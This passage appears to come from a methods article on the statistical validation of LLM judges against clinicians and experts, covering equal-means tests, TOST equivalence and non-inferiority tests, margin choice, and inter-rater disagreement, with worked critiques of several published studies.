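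The same reasoning applies to clinicians, who also differ in severity. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that the middle half of the healthcare studies with human experts had two to seven experts. Suppose clinicians' severities have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The average severity of a three-person panel would then typically differ from the average for all clinicians by 0.4 / √3 = 0.23 points, however many responses the panel graded. In a study of 1,000 responses, with a standard deviation of 1 for the differences, a judge that exactly matched the average severity of all clinicians would fail the usual test almost four times in five, because the test accounts for the sampling of responses but not of clinicians.

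### Keeping the judge that passes

Developers often try several models and prompts before settling on a judge. Suppose ten versions of a prompt all make the judge half a point too lenient, and the developer tests each on 34 responses, enough for 80% power. Each version has a 20% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. If the developer uses the same responses for every version, the tests aren't independent, so the chance would be lower, but still above 20%. Park and colleagues, for example, tested fifteen automated methods on the same 100 answers.

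The observed shift of the winning version also tends to understate its true shift. Among versions that are truly 0.5 points too lenient, those that pass with 34 responses have an observed shift of only about 0.26 points on average. Choosing the version with the smallest observed shift would make the underestimate worse.

The usual corrections for multiple tests don't solve this problem, because they guard against too many significant results. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005. In the example, this would raise each lenient version's chance of passing from 20% to about 53%. Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, notes that corrections added after the design stage reduce power, and lower power makes it easier for a lenient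 version to pass.

It is safer to check the chosen judge on new responses, as Collaco and colleagues did, and to report how many versions the developer tried. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* similarly recommends that researchers who run multiple tests specify the number of comparisons and the correction in advance.

### Three published checks

In *PersonalAI 2.0*, a comparison that passed McNemar's test may have had more disagreements between the judge and the humans than the one that failed. The tests found no significant difference in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the exception, the p-value was 0.031 and the judge's accuracy figure was six percentage points below the humans', which is consistent with six disagreements in 100 questions, all in the same direction. *PersonalAI 2.0* describes the judge's evaluations of a rival system, HippoRAG 2, as "statistically equivalent" to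 the humans'. The lowest p-value for that system was 0.289, which is consistent with eight disagreements in 100 questions, six in one direction and two in the other.

If these reconstructions are right, the judge agreed with the humans on 94% of questions in the comparison it failed and on 92% in one it passed. The confidence interval for the second comparison would include a gap of about 9 percentage points between the judge's and the humans' accuracy figures. The high rates of direct agreement are better evidence for the judge than the p-values are.

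*MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of LLMs on clinical tasks, checked three judges against one practising clinician. All four scored answers to 73 open-ended questions from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The table gives each judge's average difference from the clinician, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Criterion | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
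| Patient safety | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) | 0.36 (0.12 to 0.59) | −0.07 (−0.33 to 0.18) |
| Risk mitigation | −0.71 (−0.91 to −0.51) | 0.45 (0.27 to 0.64) | −0.55 (−0.75 to −0.36) |
| Practicality and feasibility | −0.94 (−1.26 to −0.63) | −0.83 (−1.16 to −0.51) | −1.14 (−1.46 to −0.81) |

Only two of the nine intervals include zero, those for Llama and Qwen on patient safety. Kanithi and colleagues point out that these two models therefore show no significant deviation from the clinician on that criterion. They consider the differences overall small for a five-point scale and conclude that "these minimal deviations confirm the reliability" of the approach. The largest difference, 1.14 points, is more than a quarter of the scale's four-point range.

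The width of the intervals is better evidence about agreement than whether they include zero. If they come from paired differences, as the table's description suggests, Llama's differences from the clinician on patient safety had a standard deviation of about 1.16. Its limits of agreement would then be −2.2 to 2.3, so Llama could have given almost any score to an answer that the clinician scored 3. The mean squared difference would be about 1.3 for Llama, 1.2 for Qwen and 1.1 for DeepSeek. A t-test on patient safety would reject only DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek was probably at least as close to the clinician on individual answers as the other two.

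Kanithi and colleagues also cite this check as evidence that the judge used in another part of their benchmark "tracks" expert judgment. Average differences can't show that, as Judge A illustrates. Because the study used only one clinician, it also can't show whether a second clinician would have been any closer to the first than the judges were.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, interpret non-significant results more carefully. They were choosing a judge for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. No dental expert had graded the coach's answers, so they compared three local judges, which could run on a university's own hardware, with two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each of seven criteria, they calculated how well each local judge's scores correlated with the commercial judges' scores, then subtracted the correlation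 between the two commercial judges. They kept a local judge for a criterion if the 95% interval for this difference included zero, but they describe such a result as "no difference detected, not evidence of equivalence".

The rule still favours imprecise results. One local judge, Gemma-4-31B, fell short by 0.085 on correctness and failed because its interval, from −0.170 to −0.006, excluded zero. On relevance it fell short by 0.164, nearly twice as much, but passed because its interval was wider, from −0.361 to 0.011, and included zero. Another judge, Granite-4.2-30B, passed on completeness because the upper end of its interval was 0.0001, just above zero.

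DeShong and colleagues carried a judge forward if it passed on at least four criteria. They disclose that they chose this cutoff after seeing the results, although any cutoff from two to six would have selected the same judges. They also did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

In a separate check, they looked for judges that favoured models from their own family. They calculated the intervals as if the two coaching models' answers were independent samples, although both models had answered the same prompts. They call this conservative because it tends to make the intervals too wide, but in this check wide intervals make it easier for a judge to pass.

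These weaknesses matter less in a first screening, and DeShong and colleagues plan to have experts grade answers before anyone relies on a judge. But the proposed final step would keep a judge if its agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the experts' agreement with each other. With few experts or few answers, a poor judge could pass that step too.

### What a large study adds

In a large study, non-rejection does give evidence that the average difference is small. With 1,000 responses and a standard deviation of 1, a judge passes the test of equal means only if its average difference from the clinicians is below about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval then stays within about 0.12 of zero, so a half-point shift is very unlikely.

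But the evidence comes from the narrow interval, and the test result adds nothing to it. If the average difference were 0.07, the judge would fail the test of equal means, but the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.13 and rule out a half-point shift just as firmly. An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning by checking whether the interval lies within a margin fixed in advance.

Schmidt gives a medical example of two non-significant results with the same p-value, 0.71. Both are hazard ratios, which compare how often an event occurs under two treatments, where 1 means no difference. One is 0.86 with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the other is 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. The first is compatible with nearly double the risk, while the second rules out any difference large enough to matter.

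Even a narrow interval describes only the scores used to compute it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs an example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing prompt improves a chatbot. An LLM judge scores 60 items under each prompt, out of 25 points, and the difference is −0.08, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student then grades 15 items per prompt by hand and uses those grades to correct the judge's scores. The corrected estimate is an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

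The judge had missed the improvement because it scored long answers higher and the new prompt produced shorter ones. The corrected estimate lies outside the judge's original interval, and using the judge to score thousands more items would only have narrowed that interval around the wrong value.

### Calculating power after the study

Another defence is to calculate the study's power afterwards. Researchers often assume that the true difference and the noise equal the ones they observed, and the result is called observed power. They reason that if observed power is high and the difference is still not significant, there is probably no real difference. Hoenig and Heisey found recommendations in 19 applied journals to calculate power after an experiment.

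Observed power doesn't help here, because it depends only on the p-value. For a simple two-sided test at the 0.05 level, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, a p-value of 0.20 to about 25%, and a p-value of 0.71 to about 7%. Such a test therefore can't produce a non-significant result with high observed power, which is the combination the defence needs. Observed power is lowest, at 5%, when the p-value is 1, so Judge A's perfect result would look like the least powerful study. Schmidt's two hazard ratios both have an observed power of 7%, although one is very imprecise and the other extremely precise.

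This objection doesn't apply to every power calculation done after a study. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that earlier discussions already included exceptions. Researchers can calculate the power to detect a difference chosen on clinical grounds, such as half a point, instead of the difference they observed. That figure is not just the p-value in another form, and it can help them plan a larger study.

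A study's power is still a poor guide to what it found. Suppose two studies of 20 responses each find that a judge is 0.3 points too lenient. The differences between the judge's and clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 in the first study and 2 in the second. Neither result is significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51). Assuming these standard deviations are correct, the first study had an 86% chance of detecting a half-point shift and the second only 19%. If high power made a non-significant result evidence of agreement, the first study would be good evidence that the judge is not half a point too lenient. But its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.63, which includes half a point, and its p-value is much closer to significance than the second study's. Hoenig and Heisey call this contradiction the "power approach paradox".

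## Tests designed to show equivalence

In a test of equal means, a judge passes unless the data show a difference. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the judge's average differs from the clinicians' by at least the equivalence margin, which the researchers fix before they see the data. The judge passes only if the data rule out a difference that large, so a small or noisy study makes passing harder instead of easier.

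### Two one-sided tests

The most common method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Schuirmann described it in 1987 as a way to check whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent, and researchers now apply it to LLMs. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), for example, uses it to compare exam questions that LLMs wrote with questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test.

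If Δ is the margin, and D, S and n have the same meanings as in the paired t-test, the two statistics are:

t₁ = (D + Δ) / (S / √n)

t₂ = (D − Δ) / (S / √n)

A large positive t₁ is evidence that the judge is not more severe than the clinicians by Δ or more, and a large negative t₂ is evidence that it is not more lenient by Δ or more. The judge must pass both tests, each at the 0.05 level. The overall chance of wrongly passing is still at most 5%, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both margins at once.

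A confidence interval gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests. The judge passes if the whole 90% interval for the average difference lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side, matching the 5% level of each test.

Suppose a developer fixes a margin of 0.5 points for the three judges in the running example:

| Judge | Average difference | 90% interval | Larger of the two p-values | Result |
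|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.95 to 0.95 | 0.18 | Inconclusive |
| B | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.50 | Does not pass |
| C | 0 | −0.47 to 0.47 | 0.04 | Passes |

Judge A had a p-value of 1 in the ordinary t-test, but its equivalence test is inconclusive because, with only ten responses, the data are consistent with an average difference of nearly a point in either direction. Judge B's estimated shift is 0.5, exactly equal to the margin. If that is its true shift, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many responses the study includes.

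The next table shows how often the three imaginary judges from the previous section would pass TOST with a margin of 0.5. The standard deviation is again that of the differences between the judge's and the clinicians' scores.

| Judge | 10 responses | 20 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points too lenient, standard deviation 1 | 2% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 points too lenient, standard deviation 2 | under 1% | under 1% | 5% | 5% |
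| 0.1 points too lenient, standard deviation 1 | 6% | 36% | 99% | over 99% |

With 1,000 responses, the slightly lenient judge fails a test of equal means 88% of the time but almost always passes TOST. Under TOST, a developer who wants a pass has a reason to collect more responses and reduce the noise in the scores.

Corrections for multiple tests work as intended in TOST, although they backfire in a test of equal means. If ten versions of a prompt are all half a point too lenient and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes TOST is up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 reduces this to about 5%.

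### Judge A over 100 responses

Suppose the clinician and Judge A score 100 responses, with their original ten pairs of scores repeated ten times. The average difference is still 0, but the 90% interval narrows to about −0.26 to 0.26, so Judge A easily passes the equivalence test (p of about 0.001). Its correlation with the clinician is still 0, and its limits of agreement are still about three points on either side of zero. The larger sample establishes that Judge A's average is close to the clinician's, but the two still disagree on individual responses as much as before.

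TOST therefore fixes the problem with treating non-rejection as evidence of equivalence, but only for the quantity it tests. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes the procedure for comparing effects estimated from LLMs' answers with effects estimated from people's. It describes a pass as "validating the LLM as a measurement instrument for this application". That is a reasonable conclusion if the application is estimating an average effect. A pass would not show that an LLM can grade individual responses, because Judge A would also pass.

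*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judges, uses the test in a more limited way. Annotators compared the quality of paired texts on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equally good. All eight average ratings were within 0.06 of 3, and none differed significantly from it. The paper adds a TOST with a margin of 0.30 rather than relying on that result, and all eight averages passed. But the ratings had standard deviations of 0.39 to 0.55, so some individual pairs were probably not equally good.

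### Equivalence of variances

A test of equal variances can be reversed in the same way, so that the null hypothesis is that the ratio of the two graders' variances lies outside a range fixed in advance, such as 0.5 to 2. Wellek derived an equivalence version of the F-test, which still assumes independent and normally distributed scores. Mara and Cribbie proposed versions that suit skewed scores better because they use each score's distance from the median, as the Brown-Forsythe test does.

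These tests need a lot of data. Even if two graders' sample variances are identical, the F-test's 90% interval for the variance ratio runs from 0.31 to 3.18 with ten scores from each grader. It takes at least 25 scores from each for the interval to fit within an equivalence range of 0.5 to 2.

For paired scores, the Pitman-Morgan test gives a suitable interval for the ratio of variances. An analyst picks a possible value for the true ratio, divides the observed ratio F by it, and uses the result in place of F in the formula for t. The 90% interval contains every value the test does not reject at the 0.10 level. The table gives these intervals for the clinician's variance divided by the judge's, and for the average difference when the pattern of ten scores repeats ten times.

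| Judge | Variance ratio, 10 responses | Variance ratio, 100 responses | Average difference, 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 to 3.4 | 0.72 to 1.4 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| B | 0.63 to 2.1 | 0.98 to 1.3 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| C | 2.9 to 12.6 | 4.9 to 7.3 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

With 100 responses, Judge B passes only the equivalence test for variance, and Judge C passes only the one for the mean. Judge A is the only judge that passes both, and it is also the only one whose scores have no correlation with the clinician's.

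### Non-inferiority and the choice of a grader

Sometimes a developer only needs to rule out bias in one direction. If a judge screens replies for patient safety, leniency could let a dangerous reply through, while severity mostly wastes reviewers' time. The developer could then run only the test based on t₂, which rules out leniency of Δ or more. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It doesn't detect severity, so a judge that scored every reply two points too low would pass.

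Non-inferiority and equivalence tests can also give different results when the measure is agreement. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an LLM could stand in for a human annotator, normally tests for non-inferiority, so an LLM that makes a panel more consistent passes. Its equivalence variant, meant for cases where the labels should reflect how much people vary, fails an LLM that raises agreement by more than the margin.

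*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used a non-inferiority rule to choose between LLM judges. The researchers took 79 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations with physician-written criteria, and adapted them to Japanese healthcare. Two physicians per case decided whether an existing response met each criterion, and a further review settled their disagreements, giving 997 verdicts. Nine LLM judge configurations then graded the same responses. Their agreement with the verdicts was measured by balanced F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on met and unmet criteria.

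Under a criterion set before the comparison, a judge was "not inferior" if the 95% interval for its difference from the best judge stayed above −0.03. The best judge was Qwen3.8-27B, run without reasoning, with a balanced F1 of 0.851. The table compares six other judges with it. The last column gives the average error in the score for a whole case, where 1 is full marks.

| Judge | Difference from best (95% interval) | Non-inferior | Average error in case score |
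|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.001 (−0.024 to 0.022) | Yes | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | −0.004 (−0.025 to 0.016) | Yes | −0.130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −0.005 (−0.026 to 0.016) | Yes | −0.141 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | −0.026 (−0.048 to −0.003) | No | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | −0.027 (−0.050 to −0.006) | No | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | −0.056 (−0.086 to −0.026) | No | −0.219 |

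Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell short of the best judge by less than 0.03, but failed the test because the data could not rule out a larger shortfall. Hisada and colleagues chose Qwen3.8-27B as their main judge, partly because they could run it themselves, and Gemini with low reasoning as their second, because it was the cheapest commercial judge that passed.

This rule has an advantage over a test of averages, because balanced F1 compares verdicts on the same criterion. The two methods also give different results. Gemini with low reasoning passed although it scored cases 0.141 too low on average, while Qwen with medium reasoning failed with a smaller error of 0.080. If the developer needed accurate case scores and set a margin of 0.1, Gemini's average error would exceed it.

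The paper gives no reason for choosing a margin of 0.03. With a margin of 0.02, none of the other judges would have passed. With 0.05, Qwen with medium reasoning would have passed as well.

### Where the margin comes from

The best source for a margin is the decision the scores will inform. Suppose a hospital releases a new version of its chatbot when the judge's average safety score is at least 4.0, and its clinicians would accept a true average of 3.8 but no lower. The judge can then be at most 0.2 points too lenient. The two limits don't have to be the same distance from zero. The hospital might tolerate more severity than leniency, since a severe judge only delays a release.

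Drug regulators share a standard for generic medicines, usually requiring the 90% interval for the ratio of average exposure to lie between 80% and 125%. LLM judges have no such standard, so researchers often use rules of thumb. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two models on a five-point scale. The common rule of half a standard deviation would have given a margin of 0.44, but the paper used a stricter 0.25. The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed as equivalent even though the interval excluded zero. They would have failed with a margin of 0.2.

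Careless scoring increases the standard deviation, so it also widens any margin based on the standard deviation. In a large study, where the interval is narrow anyway, noisier scores could once again make it easier for a biased judge to pass.

Another approach bases the margin on how much agreement differs between groups of people. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) measured agreement within two separate groups that had labelled the same items, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is scaled like kappa but also works for more than two people. They set the margin by multiplying the gap between the two alphas by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. They then replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and tested whether the group's alpha stayed within the margin.

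The idea is sensible, because a difference that people already tolerate among themselves is hard to call important. But the gap between two groups is a noisy estimate of human variability. If the groups have the same alpha, the margin is zero and no LLM can pass. On political statements that people had rated for truthfulness, the margin averaged 0.034 over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.030.

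The results on these statements also show how a margin can be too wide for the measure. Replacing a person's labels with random ones lowered the average alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090, less than a quarter of the average margin, because one set of random labels among 43 people barely affects the group's agreement. Random labels failed the test, but they could have passed in a more precise study with the same margin. GPT-4o mini also failed (p = 0.155), although replacing a person with it changed the average alpha only to 0.100. On film ratings, where the groups had 19 people, random labels lowered alpha by 0.035, more than the margin of 0.025, and GPT-4o mini passed (p = 0.004).

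The p-values are doubtful. He and colleagues estimated the variation in alpha by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing items at random from the data. Their formula appears to treat the number of redraws as the sample size, and on the film ratings the p-values tended to fall as the number of redraws rose. An analyst could then make the evidence look stronger by redrawing more times, without collecting more labels.

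A margin is least defensible when it is chosen from the result it is supposed to test. An analyst can always find the smallest margin that contains the 90% interval, and the judge will always pass with that margin. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, calculated such margins but warned against reading them as equivalence. They call them "exclusion bounds" because the data rule out effects larger than the bound. The bound was 0.143 standard deviations in one analysis and 0.427 in another. They advise treating the second result as inconclusive, since effects smaller than 0.427 could still matter.

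### A new version with almost the same average

Zhang and Yang studied what happens when developers replace a judge with a newer version of the same model. They had old and new versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models score machine learning research proposals. The study included no clinicians, but it gives a real example of a small average difference despite large disagreements.

Across 220 proposals, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.11 standard deviations on average. The published 95% interval, from −0.03 to 0.26, implies a 90% interval of about −0.01 to 0.23, so the two versions would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25. But Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. If a developer had used the scores to select the top 30% of proposals, switching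 versions would have changed 39% of the selection. A stretched scale could explain the shifts on weak and strong proposals, but not the changed selection, because stretching keeps proposals in the same order.

The newer Mistral model failed in another way, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote different comments on each proposal, so a developer who read only the comments might not have noticed the repeated score.

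Zhang and Yang classify these changes as a shift in the average score, a change in the order of the responses, or a loss of the judge's ability to tell responses apart. These categories correspond roughly to the mean, correlation and spread terms of the mean squared difference. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating the judge after a simple shift, rescoring old responses if the order has changed, and not using a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. An audit of about 200 judge calls can suggest which change has occurred.

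The researchers set the audit's thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tried them on other models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the audit correctly detected a shift towards harsher grading but underestimated its size, at 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 in a larger rescoring. A medical developer who has validated a judge against clinicians would therefore need to check a new version against the clinicians' scores again, using responses like those it will grade.

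### Four LLM judges and fifteen counselling experts

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports both ordinary tests and equivalence tests on the same scores. Fifteen counselling experts rated 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which one LLM played the counsellor and another played a client with a problem at work. The sessions paired each of six client profiles with three versions of the counsellor. One version was GPT-4-turbo with a single sentence of instructions, and the other two were GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus with a structured prompt.

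Eight to ten experts rated each session from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, without knowing which counsellor had produced it. The rating scales came from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. "Change talk" is what a client says in favour of changing, and "sustain talk" is what they say in favour of staying the same. Four LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5) each scored every session three times.

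The table gives each judge's average difference from the expert panel, the range of the four judges' intraclass correlations between single runs, and the number of comparisons that passed an equivalence test.

| Dimension | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Run-to-run ICC | Equivalent, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.73 | 0.83 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0 |
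| Softening sustain talk | 1.18 | 1.50 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.33 to 0.66 | 0 |
| Partnership | 0.76 | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 2 |
| Empathy | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0 |
| Overall quality | 1.53 | 1.93 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 0.51 to 0.82 | 2 |

All four judges were much too lenient on overall quality and on softening sustain talk. In their written reasons, they often praised a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts criticised shallow reflection of the client's feelings. Consistency between runs did not indicate closeness to the experts' scores. For example, GPT-5.5 had an ICC of 0.92 on partnership but scored it 0.76 points higher than the experts did.

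Opus 4.8 came closest to the panel. In the main analysis, its scores did not differ significantly from the experts' in any of the nine comparisons, which covered change talk, partnership and empathy for each of the three counsellors. A developer who took non-rejection as a sign of reliability would have approved it on all three dimensions.

However, the comparisons were imprecise. On empathy, the standard error was about 0.24 points, and after correction for comparing five kinds of grader, a difference had to exceed roughly 0.7 points to be significant. Opus 4.8's average empathy scores for the three counsellors were 0.30, 0.44 and 0.53 points above the experts', so none of these differences was significant.

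Kiuchi and colleagues also ran TOST, with a margin of half the observed standard deviation. On each dimension, they compared every pair among the five kinds of grader for each of the three counsellors, which gave 30 comparisons, including some between LLM judges. None passed on change talk or empathy and only two passed on partnership, so at least seven of Opus 4.8's nine non-significant comparisons failed to show equivalence. Two passed on overall quality, and both must have been between LLM judges, because every judge's average was at least 0.7 points above the experts'.

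A comparison could pass only if the two averages almost coincided. The standard errors were about a quarter of a point, so the 90% intervals extended about 0.4 points on either side, and the margin of half a standard deviation was probably only 0.4 to 0.5 points. The failures are therefore not evidence that the judges differed by more than the margin. Kiuchi and colleagues had not justified the margin in advance as the smallest important difference, and they do not use these tests to claim equivalence.

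A separate analysis compared session averages and gave much narrower intervals. Opus 4.8's average difference from the panel had a 95% interval of −0.22 to 0.05 on change talk and −0.13 to 0.12 on partnership, so both would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of a quarter of a point. The average absolute difference per session was also small, at 0.25 and 0.21 points, so these results were not only due to errors cancelling out. On empathy the interval was 0.34 to 0.52, so Opus 4.8 was more lenient than the panel, which the main analysis had missed.

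The narrow intervals are calculated with this panel's severity held fixed, whereas the main analysis treats the experts as a sample from a larger group. Another panel might have set a different standard, since the intraclass correlation between individual experts was only 0.20 on change talk and 0.26 on partnership.

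## Disagreement among clinicians and whether a judge could replace one

Every comparison so far has treated the clinicians' scores as the standard. But when clinicians disagree widely, as the counselling experts in Kiuchi and colleagues' study did, the difference between a judge's scores and one clinician's means little unless it is compared with the difference between two clinicians' scores.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

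Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 answers each. After spending 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

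The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the answer stated the chatbot's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised these figures only to 0.22 and 0.56.

Some of the disagreement arose because some psychiatrists scored more strictly than others. Across all factors, the three psychiatrists' averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. Every pair differed significantly, so each psychiatrist failed a test of equal means against the other two. The widest gap was on boundaries, where the most lenient averaged 3.82 and the strictest averaged 2.13, giving a 2 to 92% of the answers.

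Interviews explained this gap. The strictest psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The most lenient accepted any answer that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and doubt that more training or discussion would have resolved the differences.

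That may be too pessimistic for boundaries, because both standards are simple enough to write down. A rubric with one item for stating that the chatbot is an AI and another for suggesting professional help would probably bring the scores much closer together. The psychiatrists could still disagree about how much each item should count.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the paper interprets as some psychiatrists scoring high when others scored low. But a difference in severity can also make alpha negative. If one grader always gave a 4 and another always gave a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked any answer above another. The paper also points out that the strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the most lenient gave a 4. The strictest gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so the 96% is weak evidence that the two ranked the answers in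 opposite orders.

The figures for harm are also puzzling. The paper states that higher scores meant more harm and that the strictest psychiatrist gave the highest scores, averaging more than 4.7. The psychiatrists differed by less than 0.75 on these factors, so all three must have averaged about 4 or more, which would make the typical answer seriously harmful. The numbers would make more sense if 5 meant the least harm, in which case the psychiatrist who was strictest on boundaries was the most lenient on harm.

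Intraclass correlations can also be low because the answers are similar in quality, so the size of the disagreements matters too. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed by about half a point from their average for the same answer. This difference was largest for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts (both 0.60), which are among the most dangerous topics, and smallest for answers about ADHD (0.46).

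### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

Results on severity differ in a much larger dataset. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a written criterion. Usually two physicians graded each combination of response and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of these cases.

The paper attributes 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to the physician's identity, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to a residual. The physician's share, which measures how much physicians differ in severity, is small. It implies that their pass rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points around an average of 76%.

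Two typical physicians would therefore have nearly equal averages. Their variances would be close too, because the variance of yes-or-no verdicts depends only on the average. In a study of moderate size, they could easily pass both tests while giving opposite verdicts on more than a fifth of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the residual to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician. But their model has no separate term for the case, so the residual must also include differences in quality that the physicians agreed on. A rough calculation can separate these agreed differences from the rest. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. This is about 61% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for severity leaves 58% for reactions to particular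 cases and inconsistency. The agreed differences make up the rest of the residual, which is 23% of the total variance.

Some of the disagreement looks avoidable. When a patient's message was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for messages with no marked uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (odds ratio 1.01). A developer could reduce disagreement somewhat by adding the missing facts to test cases, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. Removing the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual pass rates changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

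### An ophthalmologist, a resident and a judge

Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, compared an LLM judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a resident, a doctor still training in the specialty. The two doctors independently rated 640 chatbot answers to questions about eyes. For the judge, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 each rated every answer, and Llama-3.3-70B settled their disagreements.

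The senior clinician gave significantly lower average scores than the resident for accuracy, completeness and empathy (p ≤ 0.008 after correction for multiple tests), but the senior's average for accuracy didn't differ significantly from the judge's (p = 0.08). If the lack of a significant difference were a sign of reliability, the judge would be a reliable substitute for the senior on accuracy and the resident would not.

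The kappas give a better idea of how closely each pair agreed. Those for completeness and empathy are weighted.

| Score | Judge and senior | Judge and resident | Senior and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Completeness | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| Empathy | 0.796 | 0.736 | 0.649 |

The judge agreed with each doctor more closely than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less closely on completeness. The results of the mean test don't follow this pattern. Against the senior doctor, the judge passed on accuracy but failed on empathy (p = 0.03), even though kappa was almost the same on both.

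The senior had also written the reference answers that the judge used, which probably brought the judge closer to the senior.

The sample makes the result for accuracy harder to interpret. Bulla and colleagues added answers that the judge had marked inaccurate, so that these made up about half of the 640. The judge marked only 4.6% of the full set of 6,400 answers inaccurate. The judge and the senior disagreed about the accuracy of 67 answers in the sample. Since their averages were close, roughly half of the 67 must have been answers that the judge accepted and the senior rejected. That is about one in ten of the 320 or so answers that the judge accepted.

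If the accepted answers in the sample were typical, the senior would have rejected about 14% of the full set. The judge's average accuracy score would then have been about nine percentage points too high, even though the two averages were close in the balanced sample.

### What averages and majority votes hide

Studies usually combine the clinicians' scores before comparing them with a judge's. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and another gives it a 2, the average is 3. A judge that gives a 3 matches this average but is a point away from both psychiatrists.

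Averaging clinicians' ratings reduces noise, but when clinicians apply different standards, the average depends on who was on the panel. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which mistakes a chatbot will make and who will bear the risk.

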